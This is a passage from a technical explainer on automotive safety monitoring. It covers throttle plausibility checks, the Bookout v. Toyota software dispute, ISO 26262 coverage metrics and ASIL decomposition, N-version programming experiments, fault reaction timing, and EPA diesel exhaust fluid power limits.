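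Separate cores are only partly independent, because they usually share a power supply, a clock and some memory. AUTOSAR's core test makes its results available only to the core that ran it, and the 2022 document describes no standard component that collects results from all the cores. A carmaker has to add one so that level 2 can react to a failed test on level 1's core.

Großmann and colleagues asked in 2016 whether safety-certified microcontrollers could replace the three-level concept. They wrote that ordinary microcontrollers were reaching their limits in performance and safety, and that the E-Gas document already mentioned multi-core processors and safety mechanisms built into the chip. Lockstep can replace much of the question-and-answer test for hardware faults, and it reacts faster. It is a poor replacement for level 2, which catches software errors, or for an external module that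 can still act when the main chip loses its clock or power supply. Texas Instruments' choice of an external device suggests that chip makers also see a need for one.

### The software dispute in Bookout v. Toyota

The best-known legal dispute over these protections concerned a 2005 Camry that crashed in Oklahoma in 2007, injuring the driver, Jean Bookout, and killing her passenger, Barbara Schwarz. In October 2013 a jury found Toyota liable and awarded a total of $3 million. Toyota settled before the jury decided on punitive damages.

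NASA's 2010 software review described a second processor in the Camry that monitored the main one. Each processor sent the other a regular watchdog pulse, and the power supply circuit monitored the second processor. The main processor restarted after an illegal instruction, an undefined interrupt, an abnormal reply from the operating system or an excessive computing load. A restart took 94 milliseconds, which was too quick for the driver to notice.

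The dispute was about the failure Drenkhahn summarised, in which one task stops, leaving the throttle open and disabling the fail-safe reactions. Tasks are separate programs that take turns on the processor. Michael Barr, a software engineer who had studied the source code for the plaintiffs, testified that a single changed bit in the operating system's memory could stop this task while the others continued, and that the same task handled much of the trouble code storage.

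According to Barr, the watchdog would not detect that the task had stopped, because a timer routine reset the watchdog whether or not the task was still running. The restart conditions that NASA listed do not obviously cover a stopped task either, since it executes no illegal instructions and reduces the computing load.

Barr's team tested part of this argument on real cars by deliberately changing the memory so that the task stopped. The driver could then no longer control the throttle with the pedal. A separate check on the second processor could still end the acceleration, but it responded to a change in the brake signal, so a driver who was already braking when the task stopped might have had to release the brake completely before the check would act. The tests showed what happens after the task stops, but not that the memory of Bookout's car had ever changed in this way.

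Barr identified a possible cause in the stack, the area of memory where running functions keep their temporary data. If the stack overflows, it can overwrite neighbouring data. NASA reported that the Camry's stack was limited to 4,096 bytes, and that checking for an overflow is normally simple if no function calls itself, which is the standard in safety-critical software. The Camry's software did contain functions that called themselves. Barr calculated that the stack could be 94% full even without counting those calls, while Toyota had put the figure at 41%. He did not demonstrate an overflow in a car on the road. He also testified that the main processor's memory lacked the error correction that NASA had believed it had.

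Philip Koopman, a safety researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, also testified for the plaintiffs and published his criticism in *A Case Study of Toyota Unintended Acceleration and Software Safety* (2014). He objected to designs in which one failure could disable both a function and its protection. For instance, both pedal signals passed through the same converter on the second processor's chip. A fault there could produce two wrong readings that agreed, even if the sensors and wiring worked perfectly. This argument is based on the design, so it shows a weakness but not how often the converter fails.

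Toyota said that the driver had pressed the wrong pedal and that the plaintiffs had not found a software fault that caused the crash. NASA's review partly supports Toyota's position. NASA engineers analysed the code with several tools and built models of the routines that read the sensors and drive the throttle motor. A program then searched the possible executions of each model for errors. The problems it found occurred only with unrealistic timing delays, and none led to unintended acceleration.

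NASA searched the program for mistakes, however, and such a search does not show what the program does after a hardware fault has changed its memory, unless the engineers include that fault in the model. Barr's team started with the changed memory and tested what happened next. NASA had about four months, and it noted that monitoring software might miss errors late in the calculation of the throttle angle.

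The crashed car could not show whether the task had stopped. NASA found that the Camry's event recorder did not store processor restarts, so investigators could not discover them afterwards. If the task had stopped, the car would also have lost much of its ability to store trouble codes. The lack of a recorded fault is therefore weak evidence that the software was working, though it is not evidence that the task had stopped. The jury had to judge the cause from the experts' arguments and the circumstances of the crash.

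The design criticism holds even if Bookout pressed the wrong pedal. A question-and-answer check could have detected the stopped task if its answers had depended on a calculation in that task. The answer would then have been missing or wrong, and the second processor could have cut the throttle motor's current without waiting for the driver to touch the brake.

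## How ISO 26262 credits a check and tests its independence

Engineers who rely on a plausibility check under ISO 26262 have to show what share of dangerous hardware failures it catches, and that a fault in the function it monitors will not also disable the check. They can calculate the share from failure rates. Independence is much harder to demonstrate, because it depends on everything the function and the check have in common. Koopman raised this kind of objection to the Camry, whose two pedal signals passed through the same converter.

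### Requirements and guidance

The 2018 edition deals with plausibility checks in several places, and only some of that text is binding. In Part 5, on hardware, Annex D covers checks on sensors as part of its guidance on evaluating diagnostic coverage. This annex is informative, and ISO (2018) states in Part 5 that informative content, including notes and examples, "shall not be interpreted as a requirement itself". An engineer may therefore claim a different coverage from the one in Annex D. Annex C, which defines how to calculate the hardware metrics, is normative, so its contents are requirements. A company can depart from a requirement if it documents why this is acceptable and has that reasoning evaluated.

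Part 6 of ISO 26262, which covers software, requires mechanisms that detect errors but largely leaves the choice of mechanism open. ZVEI's *Software for Safety-Related Automotive Systems* (2020), a guideline from the German electrical industry's association, gives the example of a range check on input data. For data that has passed through less trusted software, it suggests a plausibility check against another source or the previous value, which can catch a single sporadic error such as a speed that suddenly drops to 0 km/h.

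Part 9 contains the rules for splitting a safety requirement between two elements, letting elements of different grades share a control unit, and analysing failures that affect both. The rules apply to any pair of elements, whatever check the designers choose.

According to ZVEI, no EU directive or regulation requires ISO 26262, and a car can get type approval without it. But most contracts with electronics suppliers require it, and under German product liability law a carmaker that cannot show state-of-the-art development has to pay for the damage. ZVEI concludes that compliance is necessary in practice, though not always sufficient.

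The 2018 edition is still in force, but a third edition is being prepared. ISO has scheduled a 12-week ballot on the draft of Part 5, starting on 14 October 2026. The draft's published scope is practically the same as in 2018. UL, a certification company, predicted in *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) that the third edition would be published in 2027, which is still possible if the ballot goes well.

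### How an accelerator gets its grade

How good a check has to be depends on the Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) of the hazard it guards against. Engineers set the level by rating how badly people could be hurt, how often the driving situation occurs, and how easily the driver or others could prevent the accident. A hazard gets the highest level, D, if it could kill someone, arises in everyday driving and is hard to control. Each one-step reduction in any of the three ratings normally lowers the level by one, from D to C, then B, then A. Below A, the company's ordinary quality management (QM) is enough.

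The US Department of Transportation's Volpe Center worked through this process with NHTSA for generic accelerator systems. In the study of electric cars, Becker and colleagues used two methods to find hazards. In a hazard and operability study, they applied guidewords such as "more than intended", "intermittent" and "not requested" to each of the system's 19 functions, and identified 132 malfunctions. In systems theoretic process analysis (STPA), they treated the car as a set of controllers that issue commands, and asked when giving or withholding a command would be unsafe. They found 95 unsafe cases among 13 kinds of command.

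The researchers combined the results into seven hazards, rated them across 69 driving situations, and kept each hazard's most severe grade.

| Hazard in an electric car | ASIL |
|---|---|
| Uncontrolled propulsion | D |
| Uncontrolled propulsion, for features that work only at standstill | B |
| Too little propulsion | C |
| Movement in an unintended direction | C |
| Reduced or lost power, or stalling | D |
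| Too little deceleration | C |
| Driver's command overrides active safety systems | D |
| Electric shock | B |

The D rating for lost power is a problem for the E-Gas concept, which treats switching off the engine as safe. Under this rating, a check that cuts the power by mistake creates a hazard of the same grade as the one it is meant to prevent, so designers have to take false alarms as seriously as missed faults.

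The grades depend partly on judgment. Becker and colleagues report that their analysts disagreed on the grades for too little propulsion and too little deceleration. Crash databases help with severity, but no public statistics exist on controllability. The Volpe grade of B for standstill applies to features such as a hill-holder, which stops a car from rolling backwards and works only while the car is stationary. It therefore need not conflict with the D that the Rostock researchers reported for unintended movement from standstill. That D is reasonable because a fault in the motor's inverter could start at standstill and keep accelerating the car.

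The team then looked for causes using a failure mode and effects analysis, which works upwards from individual functions, and found 30 failure modes with 90 causes. Using STPA, they found 1,048 possible causes. The researchers derived the study's 202 example requirements from both lists, 112 by following ISO 26262 and 90 by following a US military safety standard. The pedal assembly received 11, the main control module 78 and the communication signals 9. A companion study of diesel vehicles by Van Eikema Hommes, Becker and Najm (2018) produced 204 requirements but only five safety goals.

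The Volpe researchers name plausibility checks, redundancy, fault detection and driver warnings among the ways to meet such requirements, and leave the design to the manufacturer. For example, a grade D requirement for the pedal might be that the control unit must detect a wrong pedal position before it can cause uncontrolled propulsion. Two sensors and a comparison could meet it if the engineers can show that the comparison is good enough.

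### From coverage to a fault metric

Diagnostic coverage is the share of an element's failure rate that a safety mechanism detects or controls. Engineers usually quote three classes from Annex D: low for 60%, medium for 90% and high for 99%. For sensors, they usually quote low for a valid range check, medium for a rationality check and high for the correlation of two sensors. This order makes sense because a range check misses every in-range fault, a rationality check needs a wide threshold, and a comparison of two sensors responds to almost anything that moves only one of them.

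The classes indicate what a well-designed check of each type can achieve. A manufacturer still has to argue that its own check deserves the rating.

Coverage feeds into the single-point fault metric. A single-point fault is one that can violate a safety goal by itself in a part that has no safety mechanism. If there is a mechanism, the dangerous faults that it misses are called residual faults. The metric is

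single-point fault metric = 1 − (single-point + residual failure rate) / total failure rate

where the sums include all the safety-related hardware that serves the safety goal. The target usually quoted for ASIL D is at least 99%, compared with 97% for C and 90% for B. In Part 5, the metric targets are requirements for C and D and only a recommendation for B.

Failure rates are in FIT (failures in time), where one FIT is one failure in a billion hours. Suppose that a pedal sensor has a failure rate of 100 FIT and that every failure could make the car accelerate. For this sensor alone, the metric equals the coverage:

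| Check | Coverage | Dangerous failures missed | Single-point fault metric | Shortfall from 99% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 100 FIT | 0% | 99 points |
| Valid range | 60% | 40 FIT | 60% | 39 points |
| Rationality | 90% | 10 FIT | 90% | 9 points |
| Correlation with a second sensor | 99% | 1 FIT | 99% | none |

At 90% coverage, the rationality check misses ten times as many failures as ASIL D allows. The comparison just reaches the ASIL D target.

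Assuming that every failure is dangerous is too strict. A reading that is too low cannot cause unwanted acceleration, so if half of the failures are of this kind, the three checks reach 80%, 95% and 99.5%. But low readings are the dangerous ones for the hazard of lost power, so the engineers have to repeat the calculation for that safety goal.

A good pedal check also cannot make up for weaker coverage of the control unit. If the sensor has 100 FIT with 99% coverage, the control unit has 300 FIT with 97% coverage, and all failures are dangerous, the checks miss 1 FIT in the sensor and 9 FIT in the control unit. Together they miss 10 of 400 FIT, so the combined metric falls to 97.5%.

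The metric is a ratio, so it doesn't measure how often the hardware fails. A sensor with 1,000 FIT and 99% coverage scores the same as one with 100 FIT and the same coverage, although it produces ten times as many undetected failures. Part 5 therefore requires a second evaluation, in which engineers either add up the probability of violating the safety goal or examine each cause separately. The limit usually quoted for ASIL D is 10 FIT for the whole system, and the first sensor's undetected failures alone would use all of it.

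ISO 26262 also gives a check no credit in either evaluation if it takes longer than the fault-tolerant time interval, which is the time from a fault to a possible accident. An OBD test that waits for a second detection on a later trip therefore contributes nothing to the metric for unwanted acceleration, however reliable it is.

Another metric covers latent faults, which do no harm alone and stay hidden until a second fault makes them dangerous. The tin whisker in the Camry pedal was a latent fault whenever the software stored no fault code for it. For ASIL C and D, a note in Part 5 allows designers to search for such faults once per cycle from power-up to power-down, unless the safety concept sets another interval. The E-Gas test of the shut-off paths also runs in every driving cycle.

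### What a comparison has to prove

The 99% coverage for sensor correlation is easier to claim than to achieve. The Camry's pedal comparison would detect 84% of single faults if each fault were equally likely to leave one voltage anywhere between 0 and 5 volts. If those faults occurred at a rate of 100 FIT, the check would miss 16 FIT. On that calculation, its coverage falls below even the 90% class, although sensor correlation has the highest rating.

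But the faults it misses are small, equivalent to at most about 10 degrees of throttle near the released position. If the engineers can show that drivers easily cope with these faults, they are not dangerous, and the coverage of dangerous faults is close to 100%. The coverage figure therefore depends heavily on which faults the engineers classify as hazards and which as nuisances.

Healthy sensors drift, which makes the calculation harder. Suppose that errors of more than 15% of pedal travel are dangerous and that the software accepts a difference of up to 10%. If the second sensor is exact, the comparison catches every dangerous fault in the first. But if the second sensor has drifted upwards by 6%, an upward error of 16% in the first produces a difference of only 10% and passes, so the comparison misses dangerous upward errors between 15 and 16%.

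For a sensor that outputs 0.5 to 4.5 volts, with the pedal a quarter of the way down, readings from 2.1 to 5 volts are dangerous, and the comparison misses those from 2.1 to 2.14. If faults spread evenly over the dangerous readings, the comparison misses 0.04 / 2.9, or 1.4%, of them. Ordinary ageing has therefore reduced the coverage to 98.6%, which is below the ASIL D target.

In *Calculation of Failure Detection Probability on Safety Mechanisms of Correlated Sensor Signals*, Granig, Hammerschmidt and Zangl (2017) calculate the coverage of a difference check from typical failure distributions of the sensors' analogue and digital parts, including drift over temperature and lifetime. This is better than taking the class from Annex D, but the result depends on how accurate the distributions are, and a manufacturer may know little about how a new sensor fails.

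Such calculations are most useful while the design can still change. *Quantification of Plausibility Cross-checks in Safety Related Control System Architecture Design* (Williams, 2019) proposes estimating the metrics from a simple diagram of the system, finding the weak points, and adding cross-checks or choosing a different architecture. It compares five designs for a device that measures the insulation between a car's high-voltage system and its chassis, and seven for a battery management system.

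### Splitting a requirement between two elements

Developing a whole engine controller to a high grade is expensive. ASIL decomposition lets engineers split a safety requirement between two elements and develop one or both of them to a lower grade. An ASIL D requirement can become B and B, C and A, or D and QM. Engineers write the original requirement's grade in brackets, so B(D) means an element developed to grade B under an ASIL D requirement.

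E-Gas fits this scheme well. If the requirement to prevent excess torque has grade B, as is typical for a combustion engine, engineers can develop level 1 under ordinary quality management and level 2 to grade B. The strict process then applies to a small torque monitor and its supporting parts, while the hundreds of functions in level 1 can change from one model to the next.

The split is valid only if the two elements are sufficiently independent. Suppose each element fails dangerously in one drive out of 1,000. If they are independent, both fail in one drive out of a million. But if 1% of the first element's failures have a cause that also disables the second, both fail in about 11 drives out of a million.

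Decomposition reduces the rigour of development for each element, but the hardware targets stay the same. Two B(D) elements together must still meet the ASIL D values, including the 99% target.

### Interference and shared causes

Two elements can fail together because one damages the other or because something else damages both. Freedom from interference means that no fault in one element can spread to another and violate a safety requirement. Software of different grades needs this freedom to run on one control unit. Without it, ZVEI explains, the whole program is only as trustworthy as its least trustworthy part.

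Software can interfere with other software by overwriting its memory, taking up its processing time or passing it bad data. Suppose level 2 stores a torque limit of 110 Nm and an error in level 1 overwrites it with 250. Level 2 would then accept torques up to 250 Nm. ZVEI describes a simple defence, which is to store a second copy of the value with every bit inverted. The number 110 is 01101110 in binary, so the copy is 10010001. When level 2 reads the limit, it inverts the copy and compares the result with the stored limit. Here the result is 110 and the stored limit is 250, so one of them must be wrong.

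A memory protection unit, a circuit in the processor that blocks forbidden access, prevents the overwriting. ZVEI considers it typically necessary for ASIL C and D. It takes some computing time, and engineers often have to untangle older programs before they can separate the parts. If most of the software is safety-related anyway, developing all of it to the highest grade may be easier. This avoids the extra work and computing time, but if an error gets through development, nothing in the design stops it from spreading.

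Independence requires more than freedom from interference, because it also rules out common-cause failures. In a dependent failure analysis, engineers take the two elements and look for any single event that could make both fail. For the accelerator pedal, the main candidates are:

| Shared cause | Example |
|---|---|
| Shared hardware | one converter for both pedal signals, or one supply wire for both sensors |
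| Shared information | levels 1 and 2 use the same wrong pedal reading |
| Environment | heat, moisture or electrical noise shifts both signals |
| Identical parts | terminals with the same plating both grow tin whiskers |
| Shared development | the same misread specification or faulty compiler affects both programs |
| Unintended connection | a short circuit joins the two signal wires |
| Production and repair | a workshop damages both connectors while changing the pedal |

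For each plausible cause, the engineers remove it, make it less likely, or add a check that detects its effect. For example, separate supply wires remove a shared part, while different voltage slopes make the short circuit detectable but don't prevent it. Engineers usually judge the result by argument because they rarely have enough data to calculate how often a shared cause occurs. An analysis can therefore look complete but omit a cause that nobody thought of, just as few engineers would have listed metal whiskers before somebody found one in a pedal.

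### Do separately written programs fail separately?

Shared development is the hardest cause to rule out. An obvious remedy is for different people to write the two programs without talking to each other. In the 1980s, some software researchers hoped to get very reliable systems this way, through N-version programming. Several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run on the same inputs, and the system uses the majority result.

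Knight and Leveson tested the assumption behind it in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Graduate and senior undergraduate students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of one program. Each version had to pass 200 typical inputs to be accepted. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million further inputs, chosen to resemble a lifetime of real use.

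The programs were reliable. Six never failed, and the average version failed on 0.07% of the inputs. But several versions failed on the same input far more often than would be expected if they failed independently, and Knight and Leveson rejected the assumption of independence at the 99% confidence level.

In the averages they later published, a single version failed about 700 times in a million inputs. If the failures were independent, at least two of three versions would fail together at most about 1.5 times in a million (3 × 0.0007²). The measured average for groups of three was about 40 times in a million. A vote among three versions therefore cut failures by a factor of about 17, compared with more than 400 if the failures had been independent.

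Many of the faults that caused joint failures looked unrelated, and some were in different parts of the programs. The programs failed together because certain inputs led several of them into calculations that each programmer had got wrong in a different way.

Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), and several of his former students objected that the students who wrote Knight and Leveson's programs had worked too casually. They thought a rigorous process, with rules for isolating the teams and documenting their communication, would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that their programs failed less often than those in the UCLA experiments with published failure rates. The later UCLA study,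 which the UCLA researchers cited as proof that a better process works, counted faults but did not test whether failures were independent.

Knight and Leveson also pointed to a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs from four universities. Its development method was close to the one the critics recommended, and one of the critics took part. It also found that failures were not independent. Based on the published averages, groups of three programs failed together roughly twice as often as independence predicts, a much smaller excess than in the first experiment. The figures are rounded and the programs were different, so the smaller excess doesn't prove that the better method helped. It may have helped, but neither experiment supports the claim that a rigorous process makes errors independent.

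Another objection is more relevant to cars. Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure whenever a majority of versions were wrong, even if their answers differed, but one critic argued that the system delivers a wrong result only if the wrong answers agree. Knight and Leveson replied that a system that gives no answer has also failed, which is right for an aircraft that needs its controls. In a car that can safely reduce its power, however, a disagreement between two programs is useful because the control unit can react to it. The 40 joint failures in a million therefore overstate how often a simple comparison would miss an error.

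Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when failures must be as rare as life-critical systems require, experiments cannot justify the assumption that two programs fail independently. To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 100 million hours, engineers would have to run it for about 300 million hours without a failure, which would take 34,000 years, or 34 years on a thousand test benches.

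These results favour the E-Gas approach of a simple torque limit over a second full engine controller. Level 2 solves an easier problem by a different method, so an input that is difficult for level 1 need not be difficult for level 2. This inference is reasonable, but the experiments did not test it, since all their versions solved the same problem. The question is topical again because language models have made extra versions easier to produce. The Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes new experiments with many versions of one specification, though versions that are easier to produce are not necessarily more independent.

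### What coverage figures leave out

Diagnostic coverage describes random hardware failures. A design error has no failure rate, because it is present in every car from the first day. If a programmer sets the allowed difference between two pedal signals to 4 volts instead of 0.4, the comparison will miss nearly every in-range fault. The hardware metric can still be 99%, because it is calculated for the check the engineers meant to build. ISO 26262 deals with such errors through reviews, tests and development rules, and the metric does not measure the quality of that work.

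The Camry's widened band after a pedal fault is a real case of this kind. Toyota's engineers designed the software to accept voltages after a restart that it had rejected before, so no component had to fail for this to happen.

A sensor can also work as built and still cause the control unit to respond wrongly. *ISO 26262 for Control Design for AVs* (2018) explains that functional safety covers deviations from the intended behaviour, but not whether the intended behaviour is safe. In *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems*, Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues describe an airbag that led to a court case. Its designers treated a certain acceleration as the sign of an accident, but other events, such as hitting a deep pothole, can produce the same acceleration. The airbag then inflates even though the sensor measured correctly and the software followed its specification.

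A second accelerometer of the same kind would confirm the reading, so the designers need different information, such as whether the car's body is deforming, or a better model of what an accident looks like. Spanfelner and colleagues, who worked for the certification company TÜV SÜD and the supplier Bosch, considered such weaknesses unavoidable in systems that use radar, video or ultrasound, because these must interpret a scene and predict what other people will do. They thought older systems such as anti-lock brakes were easier to handle, because these rely on fairly complete physical models.

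A separate standard, ISO 21448, now covers this gap. It distinguishes hazards due to failures from hazards due to an insufficient specification or insufficient performance, and requires the absence of unreasonable risk from both (ISO, 2022). The two standards complement each other, but a high coverage figure under ISO 26262 is not evidence that a system meets ISO 21448.

The accelerator pedal has the same gap. If a floor mat traps the pedal or the driver presses the wrong one, as NHTSA concluded had happened in the Toyotas, both sensors correctly report the pedal's position, so their readings agree and level 2 permits the corresponding torque. Even perfect diagnostic coverage does not help. A rule that reduces power when the driver brakes can help with a trapped pedal, but not when the driver presses the accelerator by mistake instead of the brake.

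## What happens after a check fails

A plausibility check protects people only if the control unit reacts in time when a reading fails the check. In the Camry with the tin whisker, the two pedal voltages were still wrong after a restart, but a driver who pressed the pedal slowly could open the throttle fully. The reaction also determines how much harm a false alarm does. An owner whose warning lamp comes on by mistake pays for a visit to a garage, while a driver whose truck slows to 5 miles per hour by mistake is stranded. Complaints about these mistaken slowdowns have started a dispute over US emissions rules.

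### Suspected and confirmed faults

When a reading first fails a check, the software treats the failure as a suspected fault. If the failure persists, the software confirms the fault, reacts to it and stores a trouble code. The software needs a rule for ending the reaction if the readings later return to normal.

Waiting briefly before reacting filters out most random errors. Suppose electrical noise spoils one pedal reading in 100 and the software takes a reading every 10 milliseconds. If the software reacted to a single bad reading, it would raise a false alarm about once a second. If it waited for three in a row, it would raise one about every three hours of driving, and with five in a row, about every three years of continuous driving. Waiting for five readings instead of three delays the reaction by only 20 milliseconds.

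Many disturbances last longer than a few readings. When the starter motor turns, the battery voltage dips, which can distort dozens of readings in a row. The confirmation time has to be longer than the longest harmless disturbance, unless the software suspends the check during it.

If the car cannot safely wait that long, the software can react provisionally, for example by preventing the throttle from opening any further until it has confirmed or ruled out the fault. If the disturbance passes, the driver notices at most a brief hesitation. Freezing the throttle in its present position would be more dangerous, because the driver may be releasing the pedal.

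### A time budget for the throttle

The fault-tolerant time interval, the time from a fault to a possible accident, limits how long the wait can be. This interval depends on the vehicle and the traffic around it. Suppose a car is crawling one metre behind another at the same speed when a pedal fault adds 3 metres per second squared of acceleration. The car closes the gap in about 0.8 seconds. It also keeps rolling after the engine loses power, so the driver needs time to brake. Engineers might therefore set the interval at 500 milliseconds.

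The table shows how a control unit could use that time. The numbers are illustrative and apply to the 2-litre engine from the earlier examples at 2,400 revolutions per minute.

| Stage | Step | Duration | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | The fault starts just after a reading, and the next reading shows it | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| Confirmation | The two pedal sensors go on disagreeing | 200 ms | 210 ms |
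| Reaction | The software changes the throttle command | 10 ms | 220 ms |
| Reaction | The throttle valve closes | 100 ms | 320 ms |
| Reaction | The engine uses up most of the extra air in the manifold | 90 ms | 410 ms |

This leaves a margin of 90 milliseconds. The confirmation time is the easiest part to change, because the rest depends mostly on the hardware. If the confirmation time were half a second, as in the Camry, instead of 200 milliseconds, the power in this example would fall 210 milliseconds too late.

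The same design can miss the deadline at low engine speed. At 800 revolutions per minute, the engine takes three times as long to use up the air in the manifold, about 265 milliseconds, and the total rises to 585 milliseconds. Cutting the fuel is faster because the throttle does not have to close first. The last cylinders to receive fuel burn it within two revolutions, or 150 milliseconds, so the engine stops producing power after about 370 milliseconds. A slow-moving car may therefore need a fuel cut even if closing the throttle could be enough at higher speed.

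### The slower clock of on-board diagnostics

On-board diagnostics (OBD) can usually wait for a second drive to confirm a fault before turning on the warning lamp, since an extra day of higher emissions does little harm. But if a fault puts the engine into a limp-home mode that affects emissions or the diagnostics themselves, the lamp generally has to come on within ten seconds. California's rules let the lamp go out again once the monitor has run and passed on three drives in a row, though the fault code stays in memory for another 40 warm-up cycles.

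Waiting for a second detection works only if the monitor runs reasonably often. Ensuring this is the purpose of California's in-use monitoring ratio:

ratio = drives on which the monitor could have detected a fault / drives that meet a standard definition

A standard drive lasts at least ten minutes in total, with at least five minutes at 25 miles per hour (40 km/h) or more and one idle period of at least 30 seconds. Drives in very cold weather or at high altitude do not count. The car stores both counts in memory, and a workshop or inspector can read them with a scan tool. The catalyst monitor's minimum is 0.336, or about one drive in three.

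Suppose a catalyst monitor needs five minutes of steady cruising and gets it on 60 of 250 standard drives. Its ratio is 0.24, which is too low. If the engineers shorten the required cruise to three minutes and the monitor can then run on 90 drives, the ratio rises to 0.36. But the monitor now has less data for each decision, so the engineers may have to accept more false alarms or improve the test.

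At a ratio of 0.336, a monitor runs for the second time after about six standard drives on average. For someone who makes two such drives a day, the lamp comes on about three days after the fault, roughly half a million times the 500 milliseconds allowed for the throttle. The ratio counts only how often a monitor could have found a fault, so a monitor with a badly chosen threshold can run on every drive and still miss every fault.

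### Choosing a reaction

The mildest reaction is to switch to another sensor, if the software can tell which one is wrong. The remaining sensor can then no longer be checked against a second one, so the Camry also restricts the throttle when it runs on only one pedal signal.

If there is no second sensor, the software can use a fixed default or a value calculated from other measurements. This works when an approximate value is enough. After a coolant temperature sensor fails, a fixed 80°C would be adequate for a warm engine, but the engine might not start on a winter morning because the software would inject too little fuel. A better substitute starts at the intake air temperature and rises over several minutes. The software can also run the radiator fan continuously in case the engine is hotter than estimated. For the accelerator pedal, the only safe default is a released pedal, because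 the software cannot calculate what the driver wants.

Limiting power is appropriate when the software cannot determine which reading is right but the driver still has to get off the road. The limit has to be low enough that the driver can easily control the car with the brakes if a command is wrong, and high enough for the car to clear a junction or climb a hill.

The system cuts the fuel when the engine is producing too much torque or the computer itself is unreliable. If the computer is unreliable, the command has to come through the separate shut-off path of E-Gas level 3. A full cut stops the engine once the car slows down, and the driver then loses power steering and, after a few strokes of the brake pedal, most of the brake assistance. Software can often avoid this by cutting fuel only above a set engine speed, as the Camry does at 2,500 revolutions per minute.

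### When a substitute value hides the fault

Every function that uses a substitute value treats it as a normal reading. In the earlier example, an air flow meter read 14.0 grams per second when the calculation from manifold pressure gave 19.7. If the software confirms a fault and replaces the reading with the calculated 19.7, the next check compares 19.7 with itself. The residual is zero, so the fault appears to have healed.

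The engine has also lost a safeguard, because it no longer has an independent measurement to check the calculated air flow against. If the pressure sensor later reads half the true value, the calculated air flow also falls by half. Level 2 of the E-Gas system then underestimates the torque if it uses the same figure.

Engineers can prevent this by storing a status with each value, such as "measured", "substituted" or "invalid". A monitor that needs a real measurement then stops when it finds a substituted value, and the test for recovery uses the original signal. But the programmer of every later function has to remember to read the status. Stopping the dependent monitors also leaves other faults undetected until somebody repairs the first one.

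Recovery should usually be slower than detection. A loose contact may give a good signal one second and a bad one the next, and a car that returned to full power each time would lurch. The software can keep power limited until the next start, and lift the limit then only if the signals pass the normal check. Toyota's software instead widened the band, which let through signals that the normal check would have rejected.

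### Power limits for diesel exhaust fluid

Nearly all new diesel trucks in the United States since 2010 have used diesel exhaust fluid (DEF), a solution of 32.5% urea in water. The engine injects it into the exhaust, where a catalyst uses it to break down nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that harm the lungs and help form smog. The driver has to refill the DEF tank. If they fill it with water instead, the engine runs just as well, but according to the California Air Resources Board (2026), the truck can emit as much NOx as 100 compliant ones.

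A warning lamp gives the driver little reason to buy more diesel exhaust fluid. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) therefore had manufacturers limit power or speed when the tank was empty, the fluid was poor or someone had tampered with the system. EPA calls such a limit an inducement because it is meant to make the operator act, whereas a throttle limit is meant to keep the car controllable.

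Most manufacturers check the fluid with a urea quality sensor in the tank. EPA's *Fact Sheet* (2026) acknowledges that a failed sensor can trigger a limit even when the truck has enough fluid and no emissions problem. If misuse is rare, even a modest sensor failure rate can make most limits mistaken. Suppose 1% of trucks run on diluted fluid in a year and another 3% have a sensor that wrongly indicates it. Three out of four limits would then affect trucks with good fluid. Reducing the sensor failures to 0.3% would lower that to fewer than one in four. These percentages are invented, and judging the policy would require real data of this kind.

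EPA has relaxed the limits in several steps. Under its older guidance, a truck could slow to 5 miles per hour four hours after the system detected a fault. A 2023 rule set a more gradual schedule for engines from model year 2027. In August 2025, EPA's *Revised Guidance for Light Duty Vehicles, Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines and Nonroad Compression-Ignition* offered manufacturers a similar schedule for trucks already on the road. In July 2026, EPA proposed to end the limits on new engines.

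| Policy | First step for a highway truck | Final step |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance before 2023 | varied | 5 mph after 4 hours |
| 2023 rule, for trucks that average over 25 mph | 65 mph immediately | 25 mph after 164 hours |
| August 2025 guidance | 15% less torque after 10 hours | 25 mph after 160 hours |
| July 2026 proposal | visible or audible alert | repeated alerts, no required limit |

The 2025 guidance counts the hours from when the fault is confirmed. For tractors and other off-road machines, if the same fault returns within 36 hours of clearing, the timer generally resumes where it stopped, so an operator cannot restart the grace period by erasing the code. Operators of these machines may also override the limit for 30 minutes, up to three times per incident.

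EPA's 2026 proposal would require a 90-second sound when the tank is low, according to DieselNet's *US EPA proposes to relax 2027 emission requirements for heavy-duty engines* (2026). The sound would start three hours before the tank runs dry or when the tank is 2.5% full, repeat 30 and 60 minutes after it is empty, and then repeat every hour. EPA was still reviewing the proposal in mid-November 2026, according to Clark's *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (2026).

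### Did faulty sensors justify the changes?

Faulty sensors were only part of EPA's case for the August 2025 guidance. In its letter to manufacturers, EPA presents no data on sensor failures and justifies the new schedule on the grounds that it would work about as well as the 2023 rule. EPA's background page *Diesel Exhaust Fluid* attributes the change to operators' complaints about lost speed and power, whether from an empty tank or a failed sensor. Trucking companies commonly complained about limits that came on with a full tank, according to the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking. Longer deadlines gave those drivers more time for a repair but did not stop the false alarms.

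According to EPA's March 2026 guidance, *DEF Quality Monitoring Using Alternate Sensor Technologies*, the engine manufacturers' association had told EPA that urea quality sensors had among the highest failure rates of any part in the system. EPA's preliminary assessment of warranty data also suggested that the sensors were a significant source of warranty claims and power limits. The guidance gives no failure rates. FreightWaves' *DEF sensors no longer required on trucks, other diesel equipment* reports that when EPA announced the guidance, it had data from 11 of the 14 manufacturers it had asked and had produced its preliminary findings in under a month.

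EPA also cites a 2021 sensor error that it says caused failures across all brands and led to an industry-wide recall. It quotes a Small Business Administration estimate that the new guidance would save operators $13.79 billion a year. The fact sheet divides this total among light trucks, heavy trucks and farm vehicles, but does not give the number of false limits assumed.

The March guidance lets manufacturers replace the quality sensor with NOx sensors before and after the catalyst. The software calculates

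conversion = 1 − NOx after the catalyst / NOx before it

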